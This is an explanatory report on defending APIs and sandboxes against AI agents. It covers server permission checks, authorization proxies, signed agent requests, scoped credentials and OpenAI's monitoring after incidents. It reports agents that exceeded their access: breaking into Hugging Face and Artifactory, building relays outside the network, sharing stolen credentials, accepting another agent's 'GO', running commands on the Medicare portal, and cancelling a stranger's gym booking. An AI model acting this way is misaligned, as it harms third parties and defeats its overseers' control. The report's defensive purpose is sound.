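A test report improves security only once someone fixes the flaws it describes. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that models make suspected flaws easy to find, while the people who review reports and release fixes remain scarce. The argument draws partly on public data from Anthropic's collaboration with Mozilla on Firefox. This shortage affects volunteers who maintain open-source software most. On this view, a report that includes evidence and a tested fix is much more useful than one that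 only describes a suspected flaw.

Models can also write repairs. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, agents have found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. On a benchmark of real fixes, a model's judgment agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. That is high enough to be useful for sorting repairs, but too low to let a model approve changes to permission checks on its own, especially since Liu and colleagues found patches that locked out legitimate users.

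A company that tests its own API has an easier job than an outsider who reports flaws, because it can change the code. Before it starts a large scan, it should still set aside time for repairs. Otherwise it ends up with a list of unfixed ways into its own service, which it has to keep secret. If it can't repair a cancellation endpoint quickly, for example, it can switch the endpoint off and have staff handle cancellations in the meantime.

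### Whether one model's tests protect against another model

An API that passes one model's tests may still have flaws that a different agent can find. OECD's *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026) describes a case in which Wiz's agent exploited a flaw in public code from the data company Snowflake that GitHub's AI repair tool, Copilot Autofix, had missed. This is a single case, summarized by an AI system, and the flaw was an injection rather than a missing permission check.

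In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four older models 100 times each against the same insecure machine. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with the web service. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies, and Gemini used 48. A defender who watched only one of these models would have a poor idea of what the others might try.

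Repeated runs with one model cover some of this variation. If each run has an independent chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that the flaw survives k runs is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, the flaw has a 34% chance of being missed by three runs and about a 3% chance of being missed by ten. But more runs don't help if the model never tests the part of the API that contains the flaw. Yu and colleagues found that attack paths tended to converge when different people used the same model and harness. A second model, or a person working without one, may therefore find more than another run of the first model.

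It is unclear how well a service would withstand a stronger model after a weaker one finds no flaws in it. Researchers could test this directly by taking a service with a known list of flaws, repairing everything one model finds, and having a stronger model attack the repaired version. None of these studies did that, and Conde and colleagues say they didn't examine services that developers patch between runs.

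A correct repair, however, works against any model. Once the tennis server checks who owns booking 5107, it will refuse Ben's request whichever agent sends it. The company's 180 permission tests try every combination of listed endpoint, record and account, so their coverage doesn't depend on which requests a model would try. A stronger agent has an advantage in finding flaws outside that list, such as those involving the old cancellation endpoint or a booking limit that nobody wrote down.

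## Enforcing permissions while the API is running

The tennis company's tests can show that the server stops Ben from canceling Ana's booking. The server's code has to check permissions on every request, because nothing else stops an agent that bypasses the app.

### What the server does on each request

In this sketch, a customer can book a court for an hour or cancel a booking. The function `refuse` logs the attempt, sends a status code and stops.

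```
 1  caller = identify(request.token)
 2  if caller is none: refuse(401)
 3  record = load(request.record_id)
 4  if record is none: refuse(404)
 5  allowed = false
 6  if action is "cancel" and record.owner == caller.id: allowed = true
 7  if action is "cancel" and caller.role == "staff": allowed = true
 8  if action is "book" and record is a court hour: allowed = true
 9  if not allowed: refuse(404)
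10  if action is "book" and (record is taken
        or record.start > now + 14 days): refuse(409)
11  carry_out(action, record)
12  log(caller, action, record, "done")
```

Line 5 makes refusal the default. If a developer later adds an action for moving a booking and forgets to write a rule for it, `allowed` stays false and the server refuses every request to use it. Customers will soon report the mistake. Line 9 sends the same 404 as line 4, so Ben can't learn which booking numbers are in use.

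The server has to take the owner and the role from its own database. If it took either from the request, Ben could claim to be staff. Lines 3 to 11 should run as a single database transaction, or two customers could find the same hour free and both book it. Every endpoint has to go through this code, including the forgotten one for the old version of the app.

Applied to the gym case, the lines would have worked like this:

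| Lines | What happened at the gym | What the lines would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: identify the caller | The agent used Bird's own account | Let the request continue under Bird's name |
| 3–4: load the record | The agent chose the reservation of the first person on the waitlist | Found out whose reservation it was |
| 5–9: compare owner and role | The server cancelled it | Refused, because Bird was neither the owner nor staff |
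| 10: check the business rule | The agent found a way to book too far ahead | Refused, whatever date the agent sent |
| 11: act | The cancellation was permanent | Never run for either request |
| 12 and `refuse`: log | The agent's own report revealed the flaw | Given the gym a record of both attempts |

Only two of these checks would have stopped the agent, and they depend on the lines before them. The server has to identify Bird and the reservation's owner before it can compare them.

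Because a request for a list has no single record to check, the server should have the database select only the caller's own bookings, and send only the fields that customers may see. If the gym's API gave every member the full waitlist, as one commenter inferred, these limits would have kept the agent from finding the stranger's reservation there.

### Supporting measures and their limits

The booking window on line 10 has to use the server's clock, because a caller can send any date. Even then, the window doesn't stop an agent from taking the best hour every week the instant it becomes available. If the company considers that unfair, it needs another rule, such as a limit on how many peak hours one customer can hold.

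Reversible deletion limits the damage when a check is missing. The server marks a booking as cancelled instead of erasing it, and holds the hour or waitlist place for a short time. Whoever cancelled it can undo that one action, and staff can undo it for longer. Bird's agent could then have put the stranger back. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time, so the server should also notify the booking's owner. Reversal doesn't help with a leak, because Ben has already read the data.

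A request quota caps how many requests a caller can make in a given period. McHire's flaw potentially exposed 64 million records. At 60 requests a minute, one account would need about two years to read them all. With 100 accounts it would take about a week, so the company also has to make accounts hard to create in bulk. A quota would not have protected the stranger at the gym, because the agent needed only one cancellation.

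In *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026) simulated traffic to a server with no ownership checks and tested a simple rule that raises an alert when one user accesses many different records. The rule caught 30% of the unauthorized requests and flagged 8.5% of the legitimate ones. An average run produced about 700 correct alerts and 900 false ones.

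Quotas can also limit the wrong party. The agents that queried the US Department of Education went through a web archive, so a quota based on network addresses would have counted their requests against the archive and its other users.

When a key or password appears in public code, the owner has to remove it and replace it. Removing it keeps new readers from finding it in the current version, but the code's history usually still contains it, and other people may have copied it. During a routine replacement, the old key can keep working for a few days while programs switch over. After a leak, the service should reject the old key at once, even if that breaks something. Replacement would have stopped the agents from using other people's FBI keys, but only once the owners or the FBI knew about the leak, and it can't undo what somebody has already done with a key.

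### BACGUARD: rebuilding the missing check

Some companies can't add the check because they bought the software or no longer have anyone who understands it. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a program that sits in front of such an application and decides whether each request may reach it. The program requires no changes to the application, but it must read the application's database and login records.

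Suppose Ben's token arrives with a request to delete booking 5107:

1. BACGUARD verifies the token and finds that the caller is Ben, a customer.
2. It recognizes from the path that the request concerns a booking, and normally only the owner may change one.
3. It looks up booking 5107. The table of bookings has a column that points to the table of customers, and for this booking it points to Ana.
4. Ben isn't Ana or a member of staff, so BACGUARD sends a 403 and the application never receives the request.

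BACGUARD works out most of this from the structure of the database and the API's schema, or from observed traffic if there is no schema. A person has to supply only the key for checking tokens. A claim in the request that Ben owns the booking makes no difference, because BACGUARD checks ownership in the database.

In this example, BACGUARD doesn't call a language model. It calls one when its rules don't cover a path, and when it has to check whether a reply contains another user's data. In Ndebugre's tests, fixed rules settled 88–90% of decisions.

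The most detailed comparison used VAmPI, a deliberately insecure API:

| Defense | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Conventional web firewall | 40% | 25% |
| One model judging every request | 83% | 7.9% |
| Several models judging every request | 100% | 0.7% |
| BACGUARD's mix of rules and models | 100% | 0% |

The attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so the 100% is better evidence that BACGUARD is consistent than that it can handle new attacks. It also blocked every attack on five other applications, three of which were real products with publicly known flaws. On a seventh application, which Ndebugre hadn't used during development, it blocked five unauthorized requests and allowed one legitimate request.

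Most of the protection comes from the database lookup. When Ndebugre gave the same facts to Open Policy Agent, a standard program for applying access rules, it made the same decisions about requests. Fixed rules alone stopped four of the five VAmPI attacks and missed the one in which the reply leaked data. The model caught that one, though Ndebugre doesn't claim that only a model could.

BACGUARD is slow when it has to call a model. Decisions by fixed rules took about a millisecond, while requests that went to a model took about two seconds. When a tenth of 300 simultaneous requests needed the model, the system handled 42 requests a second, compared with 232 without BACGUARD.

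Users may also have permission to access data they don't own. In Kanboard, a project management tool, a user can share a task with a colleague, whom an owners-only rule would lock out. BACGUARD avoids this by reading the table of shared tasks. When the database doesn't make clear whether to allow a request, BACGUARD can leave the decision to the application, which may itself lack the necessary check. If BACGUARD runs without a model, it also allows requests on paths it doesn't recognize by default. Operators can choose to refuse those requests instead, but this blocks some harmless ones until the list of paths is complete.

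BACGUARD accepts any token signed with the right key, so an agent that stole the key, as OpenAI's agents did on Artifactory, could get past it. BACGUARD would probably have stopped the gym cancellation if the gym's database linked reservations to members, but probably not the early booking, because a table of owners doesn't show how far ahead a member may book.

### What zero false alarms can hide

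In a larger test on three applications, BACGUARD blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests. The true rate of false alarms could still be above zero. For a test with no errors in n tries, the Wilson interval, which Ndebugre uses for the other results, has an upper limit of

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

This gives 3.84 / 1,735.84, or 0.22%. The result is therefore compatible with up to 2,200 wrongly blocked requests per million. If the tennis company receives 5,000 requests a day, up to 11 could be wrongly blocked, and each could prevent a customer from cancelling a booking. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, Ndebugre would need about 384,000 legitimate requests without a false alarm.

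Even the 0.22% holds only for traffic like that in the test, which came from scripts. Real customers share family memberships, change their names and use old versions of the app, and a script may include none of that. The rate also depends on the model. In a separate test, BACGUARD with Anthropic's Opus wrongly blocked 3 of 600 requests, or 0.5%, because the model flagged harmless replies as leaks. With two smaller models, BACGUARD wrongly blocked none.

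A company could first set such a system only to record what it would have blocked, and have staff review the results before letting it block any customers.

### Two other designs

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe a system called BolaZ in *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle*. ("Zero trust" means checking every request, whoever sent it.) BolaZ uses the application's source code to find the endpoints that give out record numbers and the endpoints that accept them, then traces how the app's pages carry numbers from one to the other. While the service runs, a user may submit a number only if the service would have given them that number for that purpose. For example, if booking 5107 is in Ana's list of bookings but not in Ben's, only Ana can cancel it.

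This handles cases that a simple ownership rule would get wrong. On a blog, clicking "like" changes somebody else's article, and BolaZ can allow it because the site shows that article to every reader. But BolaZ relies on what the application gives out. If the server sends every user all the records and relies on the browser to hide the delete button, BolaZ has no boundary to enforce and skips the check. The gym's waitlist might have been such a case.

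In five projects, BolaZ found 97% of the relevant endpoints and 87% of the connections between them. It reported 36 flaws across ten open-source projects, and Wu and colleagues confirmed 35 of them by hand. Their implementation works only with Spring Boot, a Java framework.

Lin, Cheng and Mao's detector works without access to source code or a database. It monitors requests and replies and gradually learns which users may perform which actions on which records. It doesn't treat a successful reply as proof of permission, because a server that fails to check permissions also answers unauthorized requests successfully. Two simpler learners that did treat success as proof learned to accept every unauthorized relationship in the simulation as normal.

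The detector raises many false alarms because it requires two independent pieces of evidence that a user is allowed to access a record. It flagged every legitimate request for which it had only one.

| | BACGUARD | BolaZ | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Database and login records | Source code and database | Traffic only |
| Tested on | Seven applications | Ten open-source projects | 64,400 simulated requests |
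| Attacks | Blocked all those tested | Stopped three known flaws and found 35 new ones | Flagged all, but blocked only about 10% |
| False alarms | 0 of 1,732 legitimate requests | 1 of 36 reported flaws | 34% of legitimate requests |

The systems can't be ranked by the last row because it mixes different measures, but the row does show how much the learned detector's performance suffers from relying on traffic alone. At its measured rate, a million legitimate requests would produce about 336,000 alerts, too many for any team to review. The detector may still be useful for picking out endpoints to examine more closely. For a company that can change its own code, an ownership check on the server is simpler than any of these systems, and the server can easily look up who owns a booking.

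### Signed requests from agents

An API owner might also want to know which callers are agents. Most programs identify themselves with a line of text called the User-Agent, which anyone can fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses a digital signature instead. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The request includes the address, so the server can fetch the public key and check the signature.

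According to the September draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at a particular address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether they mean well, and it doesn't authorize the request. An agent with a bad reputation can also move to a new address.

The minimum signature covers only the website's name and the key's address. Anyone who intercepts a signed request to view a booking could therefore reuse the signature, until it expires, on a request to delete one. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. They also let agents sign the method and path, which prevents this reuse. Stolen signing keys are harder to deal with than stolen API keys, because even after the provider removes the public key from its address, websites that have saved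 a copy may accept signatures from the stolen key until they next refresh.

Adoption of request signing is still limited. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* now lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore as signing by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. It still describes the method as niche on the open web. According to *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*, a blog post by the hosting company NameOcean, Google signs only some of its automated traffic.

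Most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't prove a model is involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's identity.

Signatures would still help the tennis company set a quota for each provider, see which provider's agents keep getting refused, and know whom to contact. But the company would still need the ownership check, because only Ana's token ties a request to her account. Even when her own agent asks to cancel booking 5107, the signature doesn't show that she agreed.

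### Keeping public data open

Many websites now refuse callers that identify themselves as automated. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) took 4,705 popular sites that accepted an ordinary browser and requested the same pages again, changing only the name given in the User-Agent header.

| Name given | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox browser | 0.5% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% |
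| ChatGPT's page fetcher | 21.2% |
| Common Python library for web requests | 23.1% |
| Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% |

Some of these refusals make sense, because site operators have no reason to believe a stranger who claims to be ChatGPT. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had blocked their imitation, they received 77% of them. A large company can prove its identity through its published network addresses, but a student with an open-source agent or a researcher whose script uses the Python library can't.

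The refusals are also hard to see. A site can list the pages that automated visitors should avoid in a public file called robots.txt, but 88% of the refusals of AI page fetchers came from sites whose file didn't exclude them. Companies that deliver pages for many sites, chiefly Cloudflare and Akamai, accounted for three-quarters of all refusals of AI callers. A statistics office may therefore be turning away users without having decided to.

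Blocking by name also gives agents that disguise themselves an advantage over those that follow the rules. On the university network, 61% of the refusals a program received under AI names disappeared when it called itself Chrome.

The owner of an API for public data can reduce the load from agents without shutting out researchers by setting quotas and offering the whole dataset as a download. Separately, the server should refuse any request to change a record or read a private one unless the caller has permission. It can check this without knowing whether the caller is a person or a program.

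## Limiting what an organization's own agents can do

The tennis company's permission checks apply to every caller. When the company runs an agent itself, it can also choose what the agent can reach and when it must ask for approval. Suppose the company uses an agent to cancel duplicate bookings every night, because a customer who taps the button twice may book two courts for the same hour. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent Carla's staff login, but that login can also cancel any booking, close courts and read private notes.

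### The "Careful adoption" guidance

Six government agencies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate applied to the gym case. The agencies are the Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on April 30 and CISA (2026) on May 1, ten weeks before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

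The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Operators should grant little access at first and widen it as they learn how the agent behaves. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. If the tennis company's app asked "Do you want a second court?", most of the duplicates would not occur.

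The guidance is not legally binding. It lists dozens of practices but gives no figures for how much each one helps, so operators have to work out which failures each would prevent.

### Credentials for one task

A scoped credential lets its holder perform only certain actions on certain records. The agent that cancels duplicate bookings could have one that lets it see each booking's hour, court and customer number, and cancel a booking only if the same customer has another court for that hour. If the job takes ten minutes, the credential can expire after twenty. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and separate credentials for high-impact actions, issued when they are needed.

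Narrow permissions limit the damage when an agent uses access that nobody meant it to use. In one of the agencies' invented examples, a company lets an agent write to any file so that it can install updates. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. It couldn't have deleted them if its credential had covered only the program folders.

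Limited permissions also restricted what an agent could do in one part of the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, a GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to one of Hugging Face's production machines. The agent could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

The main difficulty is working out what access each task needs. If the company grants too little, the agent fails at legitimate work. The API also has to offer limited credentials, and many operators don't control the API. Ana can't give her agent a token that lets it book courts but not cancel bookings unless the tennis company issues such tokens.

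Giving credentials a short lifetime doesn't help if an agent can obtain new ones. On July 9, agents that hadn't logged in got Artifactory to issue them tokens valid for a year, although these tokens didn't give them administrator rights. Once agents had the server's signing key, they could replace an expired administrator token at any time. Limiting what one credential can access also doesn't stop an agent from using others it can reach, such as a password in a script.

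### A separate identity for each agent

The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic key and keeping a register of approved agents, so that services can refuse any key not on it. If the duplicates agent has its own identity, the server's log will show that the agent canceled a booking, and the company can shut out that agent without locking out Carla. OpenAI couldn't do this with the credential that many of its workloads shared.

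An identity shows whose credential was used for a request, but not who used it. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a component used by a purchasing agent and approves payments under the agent's identity. The log looks normal because the agent often approves payments.

Separate identities also add administrative work, because an operator with thousands of short-lived agents has to issue and withdraw keys automatically, and old entries tend to accumulate. Agents can also pass credentials to each other, as they did on OpenAI's message board. To make this harder, the harness can hold the key where the model can't read it and produce a fresh proof for each request. But identities don't restrict agents on a service that accepts anonymous requests, such as the one agents used for their message board after the July rebuild.

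### A helper service is part of the boundary

A sandbox's boundary includes every service that the agent inside can send requests to, because those services act with their own access rights. If an agent can reach a package server and the package server can reach the internet, only the package server's checks separate the agent from the internet. If those checks fail, the agent can reach the internet even if the sandbox itself is working perfectly.

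OpenAI's agents misused WebCache as well as Artifactory. WebCache was an OpenAI service that gave some research workloads controlled access to web content. Although the service was meant for fetching content, on May 26 agents used it with exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on that platform. They then set up a small program there, outside OpenAI's network, that relayed their requests to other sites.

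An operator can reduce this risk by giving a helper fewer functions. For example, it can copy approved packages onto a server that has no internet connection and accepts no files from agents. An agent that breaks into that server cannot use it to reach the internet. The drawback is delay, because a person has to add any missing package.

### Isolation that survives one failure

The operator can also put a second barrier behind the first, such as a firewall around the whole cluster as well as a block on each sandbox. The chance that both fail is

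P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. But if breaking the first barrier gives an agent a credential that opens the second, the second almost always fails when the first does, so it adds almost no protection.

OpenAI's agents came close to this on July 19. After gaining control of the research cluster, they created load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to machines behind them, and potentially exposed part of the internal network to the internet. The cluster's own credentials allowed changes to its network boundary. OpenAI says its new design prevents workloads and compromised services from changing the network limits placed on them.

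Isolating an agent takes engineering time and cuts it off from live information. A sandboxed agent can still clean up a copy of the booking data, but it can't look up today's weather or compare prices.

### Approval by a person

Human approval, enforced by the harness, is most useful for actions that can't be undone or that affect somebody outside the organization. The agencies' examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They say the operator or designer, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, whereas the model that spent a stranger's test tokens made that decision itself.

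In its notice on the gym case, ASD recommends human review, particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or other users. If Bird's harness had held the cancellation for his review, he could have seen that it was for somebody else's place.

The tennis company might set these rules for its duplicates agent:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Compare bookings | Allowed |
| Cancel a second court booked within five seconds of the first | Allowed; staff can restore it for a week |
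| Cancel a second court booked later | Carla approves, because a group may want two courts |
| Refund a payment | Carla approves |
| Close a court or change its own permissions | Impossible with the agent's credential |

If the agent finds 40 duplicates a night and Carla needs 30 seconds to approve each, she spends 20 minutes on them. If only four are doubtful and she reviews just those, she spends two minutes. The shorter list is probably safer too, because a person who has clicked "yes" 36 times may not read the next request.

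The harness should show Carla the actual request and whose booking it affects, since the agent's own description may leave something out. Her approval should cover only that request, and it must come through a channel that agents can't write to. At Hugging Face, an agent accepted another agent's "GO" as authorization.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. But agents can talk each other out of their doubts, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. A reviewing model that sees only the proposed action and the rules is harder to persuade, though it may share the first model's blind spots. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has such a reviewer in its "auto-review" mode. It checks actions that need extra permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the break-in, OpenAI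 found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

### Limits on spending, requests and time

A cap on cancellations would stop the duplicates agent from emptying the schedule by mistake. If it normally cancels about 40 bookings a night, the company could stop it at 60 and have someone investigate.

Time limits restrict how long an agent can persist at a task. The longer OpenAI's agents worked, the more likely they were to leave their task's bounds, and the agencies recommend rate limits partly to interrupt long-running tasks. Time limits can also interrupt legitimate tasks that take a long time because they are hard.

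The operator has to apply limits to all copies of an agent combined. If a thousand copies each have their own cap of 60 requests an hour, together they can make 60,000. A spending cap covers only the operator's money, so it wouldn't have stopped the model that paid with a stranger's wallet.

### A way to stop and report

An agent also needs an acceptable way to fail, so the harness can include a tool for reporting that the agent can't do a task, why, and what it has already changed. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. If the booking database is down, the duplicates agent should report this and end its run, and the company should accept the report as a valid result.

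Instructions alone may not be enough if training has taught the model that only finished tasks count. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the right result, r points for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, and nothing otherwise. An agent that wants the highest average score, and thinks a forbidden shortcut has a chance p of working undetected, gains by trying it when

p > r

If an agent gets no credit for stopping, any chance of success is worth taking. Raising that credit, r, makes stopping more attractive, but if the grader accepts false reports that a task is impossible, the agent will also give up on hard tasks it could have solved. The grader therefore has to check that the task was impossible, and it should also penalize shortcuts.

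OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess both whether an agent completed a task and how it went about it. These graders reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, including other agents.

Safe stopping fails if nobody reads the reports. A manager who keeps finding the job unfinished may restart the agent with a more forceful prompt, like the one in Irregular's experiment that told an agent not to take no for an answer.

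### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI began by isolating its container-based research workloads. From July 20, it required them to run inside small virtual machines. It initially blocked all their outgoing connections and later removed Artifactory from that environment. In the longer term, it plans to add two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster, and to restrict or replace the remaining helper services.

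In October, OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

OpenAI also has its own models attack these defenses, and aims to do so continuously. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published the same month, reports that the testing agents found flaws including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The number and variety of these flaws suggest that an operator with fewer resources shouldn't assume its first design will withstand attack.

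#### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that examine a model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

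The second part reverses the burden of proof, so staff must pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false. They would have had to pause the run they let continue on June 27, because that alert was plainly not false. On July 19, even if staff had used both half-hours in full, they would have paused the run at about 13:03, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

Thirty minutes can still be too long. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted the company's credentials on their message board by 05:04. OpenAI is therefore working towards automatic shutdowns. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a November 9 announcement of Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can now stop the output of research models within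 35 seconds of an instruction, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI acknowledges that these measures have brought significant cost and delays to its research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and a hold on the largest planned training run.

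Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, approves of some measures in OpenAI's plan but objects that the company sees the problem as "mostly prosaic". Better firewalls and faster alerts contain a model that breaks rules, but they don't change its inclination to break them. OpenAI's training measures are meant to do that, but there is much less evidence that they work.

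### The hundredfold reduction

In OpenAI's follow-up test on ExploitGym, the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from OpenAI's products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise off-limits infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

OpenAI designed this test itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. It gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs, and both matter. If half of all runs had compromised something, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.5%, or 100 runs in 20,000. If the original rate was 1%, only two runs in 20,000 would remain. Even two may be too many when agents can share what they find.

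The harness and the instructions also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. If the instructions caused most of the effect, the protection depends on the model continuing to follow them. An operator should still use them, since a good system prompt takes almost no effort to add. But hacking tests that leave out these safeguards depend on isolation.

### Alerts for outside developers

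OpenAI offers a monitoring service to developers who build on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the service checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. For some types of request the service can stop the conversation, and for others it only sends an alert. It doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions API, so a developer should check which interface an agent uses before relying on the service.

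The review happens alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. In the gym case, the stranger could have lost their place before any alert arrived. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

An alert gives at most a category of concern, with no transcript, so developers need their own records to find out what happened. When a conversation is stopped, OpenAI's server may return an ordinary 403 with a more specific error code. OpenAI tells developers to stop all further actions and not to retry automatically. If a harness passes only the 403 to another agent, that agent might treat it as another obstacle to get around.

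### Whether strict limits leave agents useful

An agent that can't reach the internet, handles only low-risk tasks and asks before every deletion may save its operator very little work. The agencies openly accept this and advise organizations to put containment ahead of efficiency for now. OpenAI, which sells agents, describes long, persistent work as crucial for solving complex problems.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the task. The duplicates agent loses nothing by being unable to close a court. Ana's agent can still find a free hour and book it if only cancellations need her approval. The objection is much stronger for open-ended work such as programming or research, where nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need. An operator can let a programming agent do almost anything inside a disposable copy of the software that contains no real credentials, and have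 a person review the result. The agent keeps most of its speed until the review, which becomes a bottleneck if the agent produces more than people can read.

Overly strict limits can also be unsafe. Staff may give an agent a login with more access just to finish a job, which removes the limit and leaves the company with no record of why.

Widening access gradually is a reasonable compromise. For the first month, the tennis company could have its agent only propose cancellations, of which there would be about 1,200. If Carla finds no mistakes, the Wilson formula puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.3%, or roughly four wrong cancellations a month. The company might accept that for bookings that staff can restore, but not for refunds. A month without mistakes is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave on a night when the database fails and it looks for another way in, so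 the company should keep the narrow credential and the cap however well the trial goes.

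## Open endpoints, legal authorization and incident reporting

A server can carry out a request that the caller had no legal right to send. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents ran commands on the server behind an Australian government website that anyone could use without logging in. The prime minister called this a hack, but some security specialists doubted that it was one.

### The Medicare statistics portal

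The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, offers it to researchers, journalists and the general public, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Visitors can download totals for health benefits and medicines, but not individual patients' records.

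OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions that published statistics should answer. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The agent had trouble finding the figure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

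OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12, during a review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10. (Many reports put the gap between access and notice at 84 days, counting from June 18, the date in the United States. By Australian dates it was 83.)

The email went to a public inbox for security tip-offs. OpenAI wrote that one of its models could run commands on the server through the public reporting tool without logging in. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials.

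Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident at a press conference on September 24. He said the agent got around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests, reached non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. He called the situation "unacceptable" and said the government would seek advice on whether to refer it to the police (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

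### The guest endpoint

The next day, the security news site The Record published evidence that the agent may not have needed a workaround. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes copies of the site's code preserved by the Internet Archive. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also allowed guest access, and the site's code directed anyone using the statistics service to a guest endpoint that needed no credentials.

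The archived code also suggested innocent explanations for the rest of Albanese's account. It contained internal file names that any visitor could read. The portal saved an image in a temporary folder every time someone requested a chart, so the agent could have "written files" just by requesting one. Ciaran Martin, the former UK cyber security chief, told The Record it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

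Three days later, OpenAI acknowledged much more than it had before.

| Albanese's account | Explanation suggested by the archived code | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got around refusals | The site sent visitors to an endpoint with no login | The model found a way to gain non-public access and ran commands |
| It reached non-public files | The site's code contained internal file names | The model retrieved internal files and credentials, and reviewed source code |
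| It wrote files to a server | The portal saved an image for every chart | The model wrote files, including a small test file |

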